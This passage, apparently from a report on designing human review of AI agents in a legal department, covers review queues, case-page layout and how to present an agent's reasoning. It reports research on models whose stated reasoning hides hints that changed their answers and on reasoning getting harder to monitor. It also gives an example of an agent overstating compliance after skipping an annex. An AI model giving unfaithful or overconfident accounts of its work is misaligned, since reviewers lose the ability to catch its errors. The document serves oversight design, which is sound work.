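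Both detection rates are assumptions, and the department would have to measure its own. At these rates, the longer review is twice as likely to catch an error, so selection catches more errors only if more than half of them reach the lawyers. If a 12-minute review raised the detection rate only to 60%, more than two-thirds of the errors would have to reach them.

Eighty contracts picked at random would contain 3.2 errors, of which the lawyers would catch 2.6, fewer than if they skimmed every contract. As a rough estimate, if the risk scores of right and wrong proposals follow bell curves of equal width, the 80 riskiest contracts will contain six errors when the AUROC is about 0.68, and nine when it is about 0.83. At 0.58, the best figure in Kaddour and colleagues' test of finished work, they would contain 4.4 errors, and the lawyers would catch 3.5. That is still fewer than they would catch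 by skimming everything, so a department with confidence scores of that quality needs rules and other signals as well.

Selection lets some errors through even when it works. On these figures, 210 contracts a day go ahead without a lawyer's review, and they contain about three errors. The department now requires a lawyer to approve every contract before signature. It would have to change that rule openly, rather than ask lawyers to sign off on contracts they haven't opened.

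The formula also treats all errors as equal. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring answers by how likely they are to be wrong, how easily a reviewer could fix them and how much they matter, divided by the effort of reviewing them. The method was tested on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by this score selected almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but a reviewer could correct 102 of them directly from the evidence, compared with 43 when ranking by risk alone.

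The test used artificial errors and no human reviewers. With the formula, no answer that overstated the scope of its evidence reached review, because such errors are hard to fix. That should worry a legal department. The warehouse proposal makes this kind of error, because its statement about clause 14 is true of the main agreement but not of the whole contract. Park and colleagues give credit only for corrections, but a lawyer can also prevent harm by refusing to approve. The department should therefore rank contracts by likelihood of error and possible harm, allow for reading time, and ignore ease of repair.

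The review limit should also be set as a number of cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a percentage means little without the number of cases it will produce. Reviewing "the riskiest 30%" means 90 contracts on a normal day but 180 if the volume doubles, leaving six minutes for each of the 180. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total review time in each period, so that a surge makes cases wait longer but doesn't reduce the time for each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and requiring the organisation to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers when the load exceeds it.

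### What review costs

Managers have a financial reason to send fewer cases to people. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Fees for using the model make up 20% to 25%.

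The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, but calling it a "finding" overstates the evidence. McKinsey presents it as part of its experience so far and does not explain the calculation. The figure covers one kind of task in one industry and leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers, but this range is not a measurement.

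Expert time plausibly costs more than computing in a legal department too. McKinsey advises reducing the number of exceptions and simplifying reviews. Either change could save money by catching fewer errors, and a department that tracked only costs wouldn't notice.

Review time per error caught is a better guide. In the example, the lawyers spend 18 hours a day on review under both arrangements. They spend 3 hours 45 minutes for each error caught when they review everything, and about two and a half hours when they use the selective queue. The department can compare the cost of that time with what an error would cost the company, and use the same comparison to judge whether a fourth lawyer would be worth hiring.

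### Leaving room for errors nobody expects

All these methods are more likely to catch errors that resemble earlier ones or that occur in decisions where the agent's confidence is low. If the department tunes its rules to the errors its lawyers have found, the lawyers will see more of the same kind. A new kind of error may never reach a reviewer, and the rules will appear to work well in the records.

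Fast Company (2025) describes a legal services provider whose contract-review agents flagged edge cases and anomalies for people. The system then fed lawyers' changes back into the agents. This probably helps with known difficulties, but the warehouse contract looked ordinary to the agent, so it would not have flagged the contract or received a correction to learn from.

For this reason the department should fill the remaining 10 of its 90 places at random from the 220 contracts that the risk score did not select. In the example, those 220 contracts contain three errors, so with 12-minute reviews the lawyers would find one through the random places about once every nine working days. This raises the daily catch only from 7.2 errors to 7.3. The random places are worth keeping because they are the department's only regular way to see what its selection misses, and their results also help measure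 the whole review. When one of them reveals a new kind of error, someone should write a rule for it and check earlier contracts for the same fault.

The department can also expect problems at certain times, such as when the agent handles its first contracts of a new type or when its model changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends sending novel actions to a person regardless of their other ratings. On busy days the lawyers will want to use the ten random places for contracts that a rule has flagged, so the software should reserve those places for randomly selected contracts.

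## Laying out the case page

With the selective queue, a lawyer has 12 minutes for the warehouse contract. She can't read 40 pages in that time, so the layout of the case page largely determines which parts she reads.

The case page should first show the reviewer what the agent proposes, what it has already done, and what it left unread. It should then list the requirements the contract has to meet, with the agent's finding for each (met, contradicted or unknown) and the assumptions the agent made. The documents and the full trace should stay closed until the reviewer opens them.

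The most direct evidence on this layout comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 participants each. The participants all worked for a large technology firm, had some experience with agents, and dealt with everyday questions such as ticket prices. How far the results apply to lawyers depends on how lawyers check work, which other researchers have asked them about.

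### Why a full log and a short summary both fail

The three studies used Magentic-UI, which several of the same researchers helped build. It is a system for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. Its screen shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions and regular screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, and a summary of the answer appears at the end.

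In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got these wrong:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart;
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site;
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

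In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

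The recipe errors resemble the warehouse case. In most of them, the agent never scrolled to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the page. The one pizza failure had a different cause. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries and believed the log, which recorded three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

Nine of the 12 participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Several focused on the final result, and others looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. Some reviewers will therefore read only the result and what the page shows next to it.

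In the full log for the warehouse contract, the lawyer could find the missing step only by comparing the list of annexes with the files the agent opened. She could not find it from a short summary such as "Compared the agreement with the liability policy; clause 14 complies", which is accurate but leaves out both the annexes and the list of files opened.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter presentations by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. Each design linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace stayed available.

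| Design | What it showed | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes, joined by arrows in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what a correct answer required, and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

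The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. Participants also spent the most time with the specification, which may have helped. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. The ranking therefore gave the researchers a good reason to test the specification properly, but it doesn't establish that the design works better.

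Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows the overall process but not how well the agent carried out each step. A flowchart of the warehouse case might read "open agreement, look up policy, open annexes, compare, propose", and a lawyer would approve of those steps. The "open annexes" box would not show that the agent skipped one of the annexes.

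The specification had the opposite weakness. Some participants couldn't tell how the agent had reached its answer, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation design. One participant still ranked it first because it was the only design that showed what the agent couldn't find.

### Linking requirements and assumptions to the evidence

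The third study tested an interface that put the specification and the trace on one page. Below the agent's answer, each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A list of assumptions followed. Clicking an item scrolled to the trace lines and screenshots it was based on and highlighted them.

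Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a recreation of the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the two interfaces.

| Measure | Original trace | Linked list | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
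| Time per answer when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between two averages relative to the spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. Of the four intervals, only the one for confidence on missed errors excludes zero, and only narrowly. The paper presents faster error-finding as a benefit of the new design, but the interval for that result is also compatible with no benefit.

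The gain in accuracy is even weaker than it looks. The two percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the difference is that they rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the linked list. They were also more confident about the 11 errors they missed with the linked list than about the 11 they missed with the original trace.

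The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They wrote the lists and highlights by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. One participant remarked that the tick made the system seem "100% confident". Many participants checked parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A real product would also have to generate the lists automatically, which could introduce more mistakes.

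Participants took just under four minutes per answer, close to the 3.6 minutes the lawyers would have if they reviewed every contract. The department still shouldn't expect to catch 54% of errors. Half of the answers in the study were wrong, compared with one in 25 in the lawyers' queue, so the participants had much more reason to look for mistakes. Many also redid the task themselves in the browser. A lawyer knows her subject, which is an advantage, but the study can't show how much that would help.

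A linked list is still a sensible starting point, because it gives the reviewer specific things to check and seems to take no longer than reading the trace. But the department would have to change where the ticks come from, and the list would have to suit how lawyers work.

### How lawyers say they check work

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) reports how four lawyers, each with no more than five years' experience since qualifying, said they review another lawyer's output. The first compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. The second works out what the answer should contain; if there are five exceptions, for example, all five must be present. The third follows the citations, searches the rest of the contract for key words in case the answer missed something, then scrolls through the whole document. The fourth looks for gaps and for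 provisions that affect one another.

Three of the four therefore look for omissions as well as mistakes. They are describing good practice and may do less on a busy day, but searching the whole contract for "liability" would uncover the problem in Annex 3.

LeMAJ, the method that Enguehard and colleagues built from these interviews, splits an answer into self-contained points and tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds important points the answer left out and tags them as missing. In the paper's set of answers about contracts, people tagged 24 points as incorrect and 857 as missing. Lawyers can disagree about what an answer should include, and the answers came from an older generation of models. Even so, a case page that only helps lawyers check what the agent wrote may address the smaller part of the problem.

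Splitting answers into points also made reviewers more consistent. On 150 answers about contracts, two legal experts agreed about correctness 77% of the time when they rated whole answers on a five-point scale, and 88% of the time when they tagged separate points. Agreement on relevance rose only from 53% to 54%. The experts could also agree and both be wrong, for example if they overlooked the same annex. The researchers work at Robin AI, which sells legal AI software, and at AWS, so independent confirmation would be useful.

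The agent's reason for accepting the warehouse contract can be split into two points, that clause 14 limits liability to one year's fees and that this limit meets the policy. A lawyer can confirm both in under a minute. Splitting the reason doesn't reveal the lower limit in Annex 3, which the agent left out, so someone still has to check the annex.

The lawyer also needs the original wording. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025), 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession described how they read. Fifteen said they relied on skimming long documents often or very often, although some of the 22 warned that skimming leads to serious mistakes, such as missing a hidden clause. Participants also said cross-references were hard to follow, and several relied on keyword search.

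The researchers showed them a prototype that keeps the whole text on screen but prints the less important words in grey. Ten of the 22 preferred this to an AI-generated summary, mainly because they could check the original wording, and four preferred the summary. One of the ten said of summaries, "I don't know what got left out". Others didn't trust the grey text either, because words such as "at least", or the difference between "must" and "may", can change an obligation.

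The participants gave opinions on a demonstration that used research papers instead of contracts, and Swoopes and colleagues did not measure whether anyone read more accurately. But the participants resemble the lawyers in the example much more than technology staff do. Their answers support quoting a clause in full wherever its wording matters and letting the reviewer search every document in the file.

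### From an item on the list to the document

The links between the list and the documents need careful design. In *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people without legal training each read two Chinese criminal judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and one in a system that added a summary, a timeline and a table of evidence. Each item had a link that opened the judgment alongside it and highlighted the relevant text. The surrounding paragraphs stayed visible, so readers could check whether the system had taken a passage out of context.

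Participants using the system finished in an average of 10.4 minutes, compared with 14.7 without it, and rated their understanding at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.0. Their scores on a comprehension test rose from 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 2.2, so comprehension may not have improved. As in the third Magentic-UI study, the clearest change was in how people felt about their answers. Lawyers would probably save less time, since they are used to legal language.

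Participants also rated the plain PDF easiest to verify, at 5.5 out of 7 against 4.6 for the linked system. Yet 13 of the 16 ranked the linked system first for checking sources efficiently. Both opinions make sense because links make it quick to check the passages the system selected, but readers need the whole document to see what it left out. One participant complained that a single link could open several passages, all of which then needed reading.

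Chen and colleagues checked the system's content by hand before the study, so the results can't show whether such links help people catch errors. A link to clause 14 would be convenient for the lawyer, but it would take her only to the part of the contract the agent got right.

### What the agent's own account leaves out

The case page therefore needs information that the agent's explanation doesn't contain, starting with the assumptions the agent made. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study liked seeing these, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, some participants disagreed with the assumptions and would have made different choices. For the warehouse contract, the agent might have assumed that "one year's fees" excludes the installation charge, but a lawyer may know that the company reads its policy differently.

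A list of assumptions includes only the choices that a person or program has recognised as choices. In the warehouse case, the decisive assumption is that Annex 3 does not change clause 14, and an agent that overlooked the annex is unlikely to list that assumption. Two participants in the third study were rightly suspicious when a page listed few or no assumptions.

The page should also show what the agent looked for and did not find, and what it used instead. The aquarium page should have labeled the youth price as an estimate. The warehouse page should list the supplier's insurance certificate as missing and note that the agent has asked for it.

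Sources the agent never consulted are harder to list because there could be endlessly many. The page can instead check the agent's work against a fixed list, such as the documents attached to the contract. Ordinary software can do this from the log and display "Annex 3 not opened" without relying on anything the agent wrote. None of these studies tested such a line, but it is easy to build and directly shows the mistake in the example.

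A lawyer also has to treat a requirement that the evidence contradicts differently from one that remains unknown. If the agent has found a clause that breaks the policy, she checks the clause and amends the contract, but if nobody has established whether the contract complies, she or a colleague has to read further. In the second study's checklist, an empty box could mean that the agent had not met a requirement or that it had got it wrong, so the researchers separated "contradicted" from "unknown" in the third study.

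The department can reduce false ticks by having the software mark a requirement as met only when every listed document has been opened. Under this rule, the liability requirement would stay "unknown" even though clause 14 complies. The rule would also produce unknowns that don't matter, for example when an unopened annex contains only floor plans, and lawyers would soon ignore a warning that appeared on most cases. The department could exempt certain types of annex, but a supplier might put an important term in one of them.

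The lawyers should write the requirements themselves, once for each type of contract. If the agent wrote a new list for every case and left out a requirement, reviewers couldn't tell from the list that it was missing.

### The page for the warehouse contract

The table shows a complete page for the warehouse contract. The first three rows appear at the top, the next two below them, and the rest open on request.

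| Element | What the lawyer sees | What it would reveal | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "Accept", with a note that approval allows the company to sign | The decision she has to make | Whether the proposal is right |
| Actions already taken | The full email to the supplier and the register entry "terms checked" | That the supplier has been told the company has no objection to the other terms | Whether the supplier has relied on it |
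| Document check | "3 of 4 documents opened. Not opened: Annex 3, service levels" | The missing step | Whether the agent understood the documents it opened, or whether others exist outside the file |
| Requirements | Liability of at least one year's fees: unknown. Clause 14 complies, Annex 3 unread. Insurance: unknown, certificate not found | That the agent has not done enough to justify "accept" | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
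| Assumptions | "One year's fees" excludes the installation charge | Choices the lawyer might make differently | Assumptions the agent did not recognise |
| Linked clause | Clause 14 in full, at its place in the agreement | A misquotation, or a condition in the next paragraph | A conflicting term in another document |
| Search | Every use of "liability" in all four documents | The limit in Annex 3 | A limit in different words, or on a scanned page the software can't read |
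| Full trace | The six tool calls and their results | The order of the steps and the details of each | A step the agent did not take, unless she compares the lines |

The page shows the email itself because an agent's description of its actions can be wrong, as with the missing item in the pizza order. The top part should fit on one screen. Six participants in the third study said the linked interface took a lot of learning, and two suggested using fewer panels.

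With this page, the lawyer can see within seconds that the agent didn't open Annex 3. If Annex 3 takes up four of the ten annex pages, she needs about three minutes to read it properly, at a pace that would cover the whole contract in half an hour. She finds the limit of one month's fees, confirms in clause 2 that the annexes prevail, and chooses "amend". She also knows she must write to the supplier to correct the agent's email. She has time for all of this in a 12-minute review, but in a 3.6-minute review, reading the annex would take most of the time.

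The page works well here partly because its design starts from this mistake. If the agent had instead opened Annex 3 but overlooked the limit, the document check would read "4 of 4 documents opened" and the liability requirement would read "met". The top of the page would then reassure the lawyer, much as the green ticks may have reassured the participants in the third study. She would find the error only by searching for "liability" or reading the annex.

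More careful wording would help a little. "Agent reports: met, based on clause 14 only" is more accurate than a green tick, and it might prompt a lawyer who knows that annexes can override the agreement to look further. The page would need different information to reveal other mistakes. If the agent had opened last year's version of the agreement, the lawyer could see this only if the page showed each document's date and compared it with the latest version on file. If the supplier had forgotten to attach a fourth annex, that annex would also be missing from the list of documents, so the check would not detect the omission. The department should therefore test the page on past contracts with several kinds of known mistake before the lawyers rely on it.

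A claims handler could use the same layout, with the customer's submitted documents replacing the annexes and the terms of the insurance policy serving as the requirements. The layout works less well for an agent that searches the open web, because there is no complete list of sources to compare with its work, so the page can show only where the agent looked. One participant in the third study said that reviewers could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

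## Presenting the agent's reasoning

The page for the warehouse contract shows what the agent proposes but doesn't yet have a place for its reasons. Lawyers will expect reasons, because they are used to colleagues who explain their advice. The best-supported choice is a short justification that the lawyer can check against the documents, with any longer account of the model's thinking behind a link. A fluent explanation that the lawyer can't check can make a wrong proposal more convincing.

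### Three kinds of text labelled "reasoning"

An interface may use the label "reasoning" for three different texts. The raw chain of thought is what the model wrote before answering, including ideas it dropped. A summary condenses that text, and a second model may write it. An explanation written after the decision is new text that the model produces when someone asks why it proposed, say, "accept". The reasons it gives can fit the decision without having influenced it.

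As of late 2026, most developers who build on the leading commercial models can't show the raw text of the model's reasoning, because they never receive it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude models return at most a summary written by a different model, and the current ones include it only if the developer asks. OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text of its hosted models either. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts" that developers can switch on. The raw text is available for some models that a company can run on its own computers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on.

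OpenAI also offers summaries, but they aren't guaranteed. JD42 reported in the OpenAI developer forum post *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one type had stopped arriving. Google tells developers in its Japanese guide *Gemini の思考* to allow for empty or missing summaries. When there is no summary, the case page should show "no summary available", because a lawyer could take a blank space to mean that the model had no doubts.

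A developer might try to get around these limits by asking the model to set out its thinking in the answer, but Anthropic says that several of its current models may refuse. The developer can still ask for the evidence behind a proposal and any unresolved questions, which are more useful to a lawyer.

The department should ask its supplier which text the product shows, and label it accurately. If the text is a summary by a second model, the label could read "Summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model", though the wording is clumsy. None of the studies below tested whether such a label changes how people read the text.

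### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer, even if that answer is wrong. For example, the agent's reason for accepting the warehouse contract is true and may well be faithful, but the proposal is wrong.

Unfaithful reasons cause a different problem. Suppose the supplier's covering note claimed that the company's general counsel approved these terms last year, and this claim tipped the agent towards "accept". The agent could still cite clause 14 as its reason, and the lawyer would find the clause as described. She would not know that the agent had relied on an unverified claim from the supplier.

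Researchers test for this by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six types of hint on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also found that when training led a model to use hints more, its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

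These results are now dated, and the percentages depend heavily on the method. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the higher figure may reflect more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and changes to the model in the meantime. Three studies of this model produced figures from 39% to 75%, so no single figure deserves much weight.

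Young tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. They acknowledged a hint that claimed to come from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but an expert's supposed opinion only 54% of the time, and a claim that the model itself had given that answer before only 36% of the time. A supplier might write something like those last two hints in a covering note.

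Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer a user would read. In a rough count based on key words, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. One model mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A lawyer who sees only the final justification therefore reads the less revealing text. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking, but Young did not test any provider's summaries, so it isn't clear whether they mention the hint about as often as the chains of thought or as rarely as the answers.

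Some researchers think hint tests make models' reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for key words can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Its experiments used three fairly small models. Young also cites an argument that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it is an imperfect record of what happened inside it. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

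The lawyer should therefore take it seriously when the agent's reasoning mentions something improper, such as the supplier's claim about the general counsel, but she learns very little from its absence. A page that lists everything the agent read, including the covering note, protects her better than any account of how the model interpreted it.

### Finding faults in written reasoning

Even perfectly faithful reasoning helps only if people notice its errors. The largest direct test of whether they do is *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 800 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

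The researchers checked the reasoning for faults, then planted one of three types of error in most of it. An omission removed a step that the verdict depended on, a contradiction made the reasoning conflict with itself, and an invention added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

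| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and gave a rating of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 14.5% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 13.0% |

The 15.5% in the first row are false alarms, so some of the 39% who reported an error in the omission group were probably guessing or objecting to something else. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning that six models had written without any planted errors, and omissions were the most common fault. Omissions, the kind of fault in the warehouse contract, are therefore the faults people are worst at finding and most likely to meet.

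The results also depended on the verdict. When it matched the accepted answer, participants reported 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 4% of the sound reasoning. When it didn't match, the figures rose to 48% and 27%. Participants who disliked the conclusion apparently looked for a fault or assumed there was one. A lawyer has no reason to dislike "accept" on an ordinary-looking contract, so her chance of reporting an omission is probably closer to 31%, even though the proposal is wrong.

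Participants also read the reasoning in one of three tones: confident ("definitely", "obvious"), neutral, or hedged ("might", "perhaps"). They reported errors 40.5% of the time with the confident tone, 47.0% with the neutral one and 50.4% with the hedged one, while their agreement and trust barely changed. The effect was strongest for omissions. The confident wording seems to have made people look less carefully, but part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. The averages apparently include sound reasoning, since the three error types alone average 58%.

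Moral judgments by online workers are very different from contract review, because the questions often have no settled answer and the participants couldn't look anything up. A lawyer can open clause 14, so she should do better at spotting contradictions and inventions. I don't expect her to do better at spotting omissions.

 

The study's participants had all the material in front of them and could have worked out the missing step themselves. In the warehouse case, the missing material is in a file that neither the agent nor, so far, the lawyer has opened. Participants were also all asked directly whether there was an error, and most of the reasoning they saw contained one. Nobody asks the lawyers this question as they work through their queue, where errors are rare.

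### Whether to show reasons at all

Given these results, the lawyer might do better without any explanation. The usual worry is overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of their joint decisions.

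More recent work on people with relevant expertise had similar results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, and the online workers 76%. With written reasoning, these figures rose to 75% and 80%. Overall, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, but highlighting the relevant parts of the text did not. The tutors resemble the lawyers more than most people in this research do, because they know the subject and aren't engineers. Their expertise protected them somewhat, but with written reasoning alone, their lead over the online workers was no longer statistically significant.

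Other studies found that explanations can help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way out of mazes with an AI system's help. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that few explanations do this.

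This account fits the conflicting results fairly well. A route drawn through a maze is a complete proof because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit, but a paragraph explaining why a review is positive doesn't prove that it is, so the reader still has to judge the review.

A contract falls somewhere between these two cases. The agent's reason about clause 14 makes one statement easy to check. But the proposal also depends on no other term lowering the limit, and the reason doesn't make that any easier to check. A good explanation would focus on this second, harder check.

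If the page left out the agent's reasons, the lawyer would have to work out for herself which clause the agent had relied on, and she would lose the chance to notice a plainly bad argument. If she amends the contract, she also needs to know what the agent took to be settled. The page should therefore keep the reasons, but in a form she can check.

### Writing reasons that a lawyer can check

The simplest change the department can make is to instruct the agent to leave out words such as "clearly" and "fully compliant", and have software flag any that remain. The study of 800 people tested the effect of wording directly, though not on lawyers. Hedged wording did slightly better than neutral wording, but the difference was small, and if the agent writes "may" in every sentence, the lawyer can't tell when it signals real doubt. It therefore seems better for the agent to use neutral wording and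 express doubt only where there is a specific reason for it.

Each reason should also link to the passage it is based on. This has had some testing. On wrong answers, the citation design in the Magentic-UI studies came between the flowchart and the checklist, and the highlighting in the tutoring study at least did no harm. But people may not follow the links. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign of accuracy. Quoting the decisive words next to the reason would help a little, because the lawyer could read them without clicking.

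A third option is to show the strongest reason against the proposal. People in the moral judgment study reported more errors when they disagreed with the verdict, and a good counterargument might prompt the same scrutiny in someone who has no initial objection. It could also produce more false alarms, as disagreement did in that study. This idea hasn't been tested with reviewers of agents' decisions, and Park and colleagues say their own suggestions for prompting closer scrutiny are also untested.

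The closest evidence comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which showed people a model's two best candidate answers on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. When the model was right, people scored 17 percentage points higher than they did unaided. When it was wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant. Showing an alternative was therefore not enough to protect people from the model's mistakes. An argument against a proposal gives a reader more information than a second answer alone, but the department shouldn't assume that it will be enough.

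In another arm of the same study, people answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. They did not show the same lopsided pattern, but on questions the model got right, they scored 25 points lower than people who saw the two candidates. Withholding the agent's view therefore also has a drawback, which matters for any design that asks lawyers to record their own view first.

The last option is to ask reviewers what is missing. The only evidence for this comes from AI models that looked for the planted errors in place of people. The models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 90% when asked about missing steps, but the second question also led them to report errors in half of the sound reasoning. Lawyers might respond similarly, and they would soon click past a standing question such as "Is anything missing?" A question about a particular document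 is harder to dismiss and quicker to answer.

### The warehouse rationale, rewritten

Suppose the agent had justified its proposal like this:

> Clause 14 clearly limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, which fully complies with company policy. There is no doubt that the supplier's terms are acceptable.

The first sentence is true apart from its tone. The second extends a finding about one clause to the whole contract, and the confident wording helps to hide the jump. A version built on the choices above would separate what the agent found from what it didn't check:

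| Line | Text on the case page | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Clause 14 of the main agreement limits liability to one year's fees. The policy requires at least one year's fees. | The agent, with a link to each passage |
| Not checked | The agent did not open Annex 3, service levels. | Ordinary software, from the log |
| Strongest reason against "accept" | Under clause 2 the annexes prevail over the main agreement, so a lower limit in Annex 3 would override clause 14. | The agent, in answer to a fixed instruction |
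| Question for the reviewer | Does Annex 3 limit the supplier's liability? | A template, which software fills in when a document is unopened |

The new version takes perhaps 20 seconds to read and shows the lawyer where to spend the next three minutes. It also makes "accept" look premature. In practice, the software should send such a case back to the agent with an instruction to open Annex 3 before bringing in a lawyer.

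The third line is the least dependable. The agent had read clause 2, so it could have made the point, but an agent that overlooked the annex might just as easily have raised a trivial objection about the missing insurance certificate. The lawyers could write the warning about annexes themselves, once, for every contract with a clause like clause 2. A separate AI system could also look for objections, but that brings its own problems.

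Like the document check, this format is weaker if the agent opens Annex 3 but misses the limit. The department can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to state a finding for each document. The agent would then write "Annex 3 contains no limit on liability", which the lawyer could disprove with one search for "liability". A general statement such as "Annexes reviewed, no issues found" would give her no specific claim to check.

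## Presenting the agent's tool use

The rewritten reasons help the lawyer judge the proposal to accept the contract. She also has to judge what the agent has already done, because two of its six tool calls had effects: the email to the supplier and the entry in the register. In its technical form, the register call might look like this:

`update_records(register="contracts", supplier=4471, status="TC")`

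A lawyer might guess that "TC" means "terms checked", but she can't tell from this line how many records changed, what the new status allows other people to do, or whether anyone can reverse it. The case page should replace the line with a statement of effects showing what changed, for whom, how many records or how much money it involved, whether anyone can undo it, and who authorized the agent to act.

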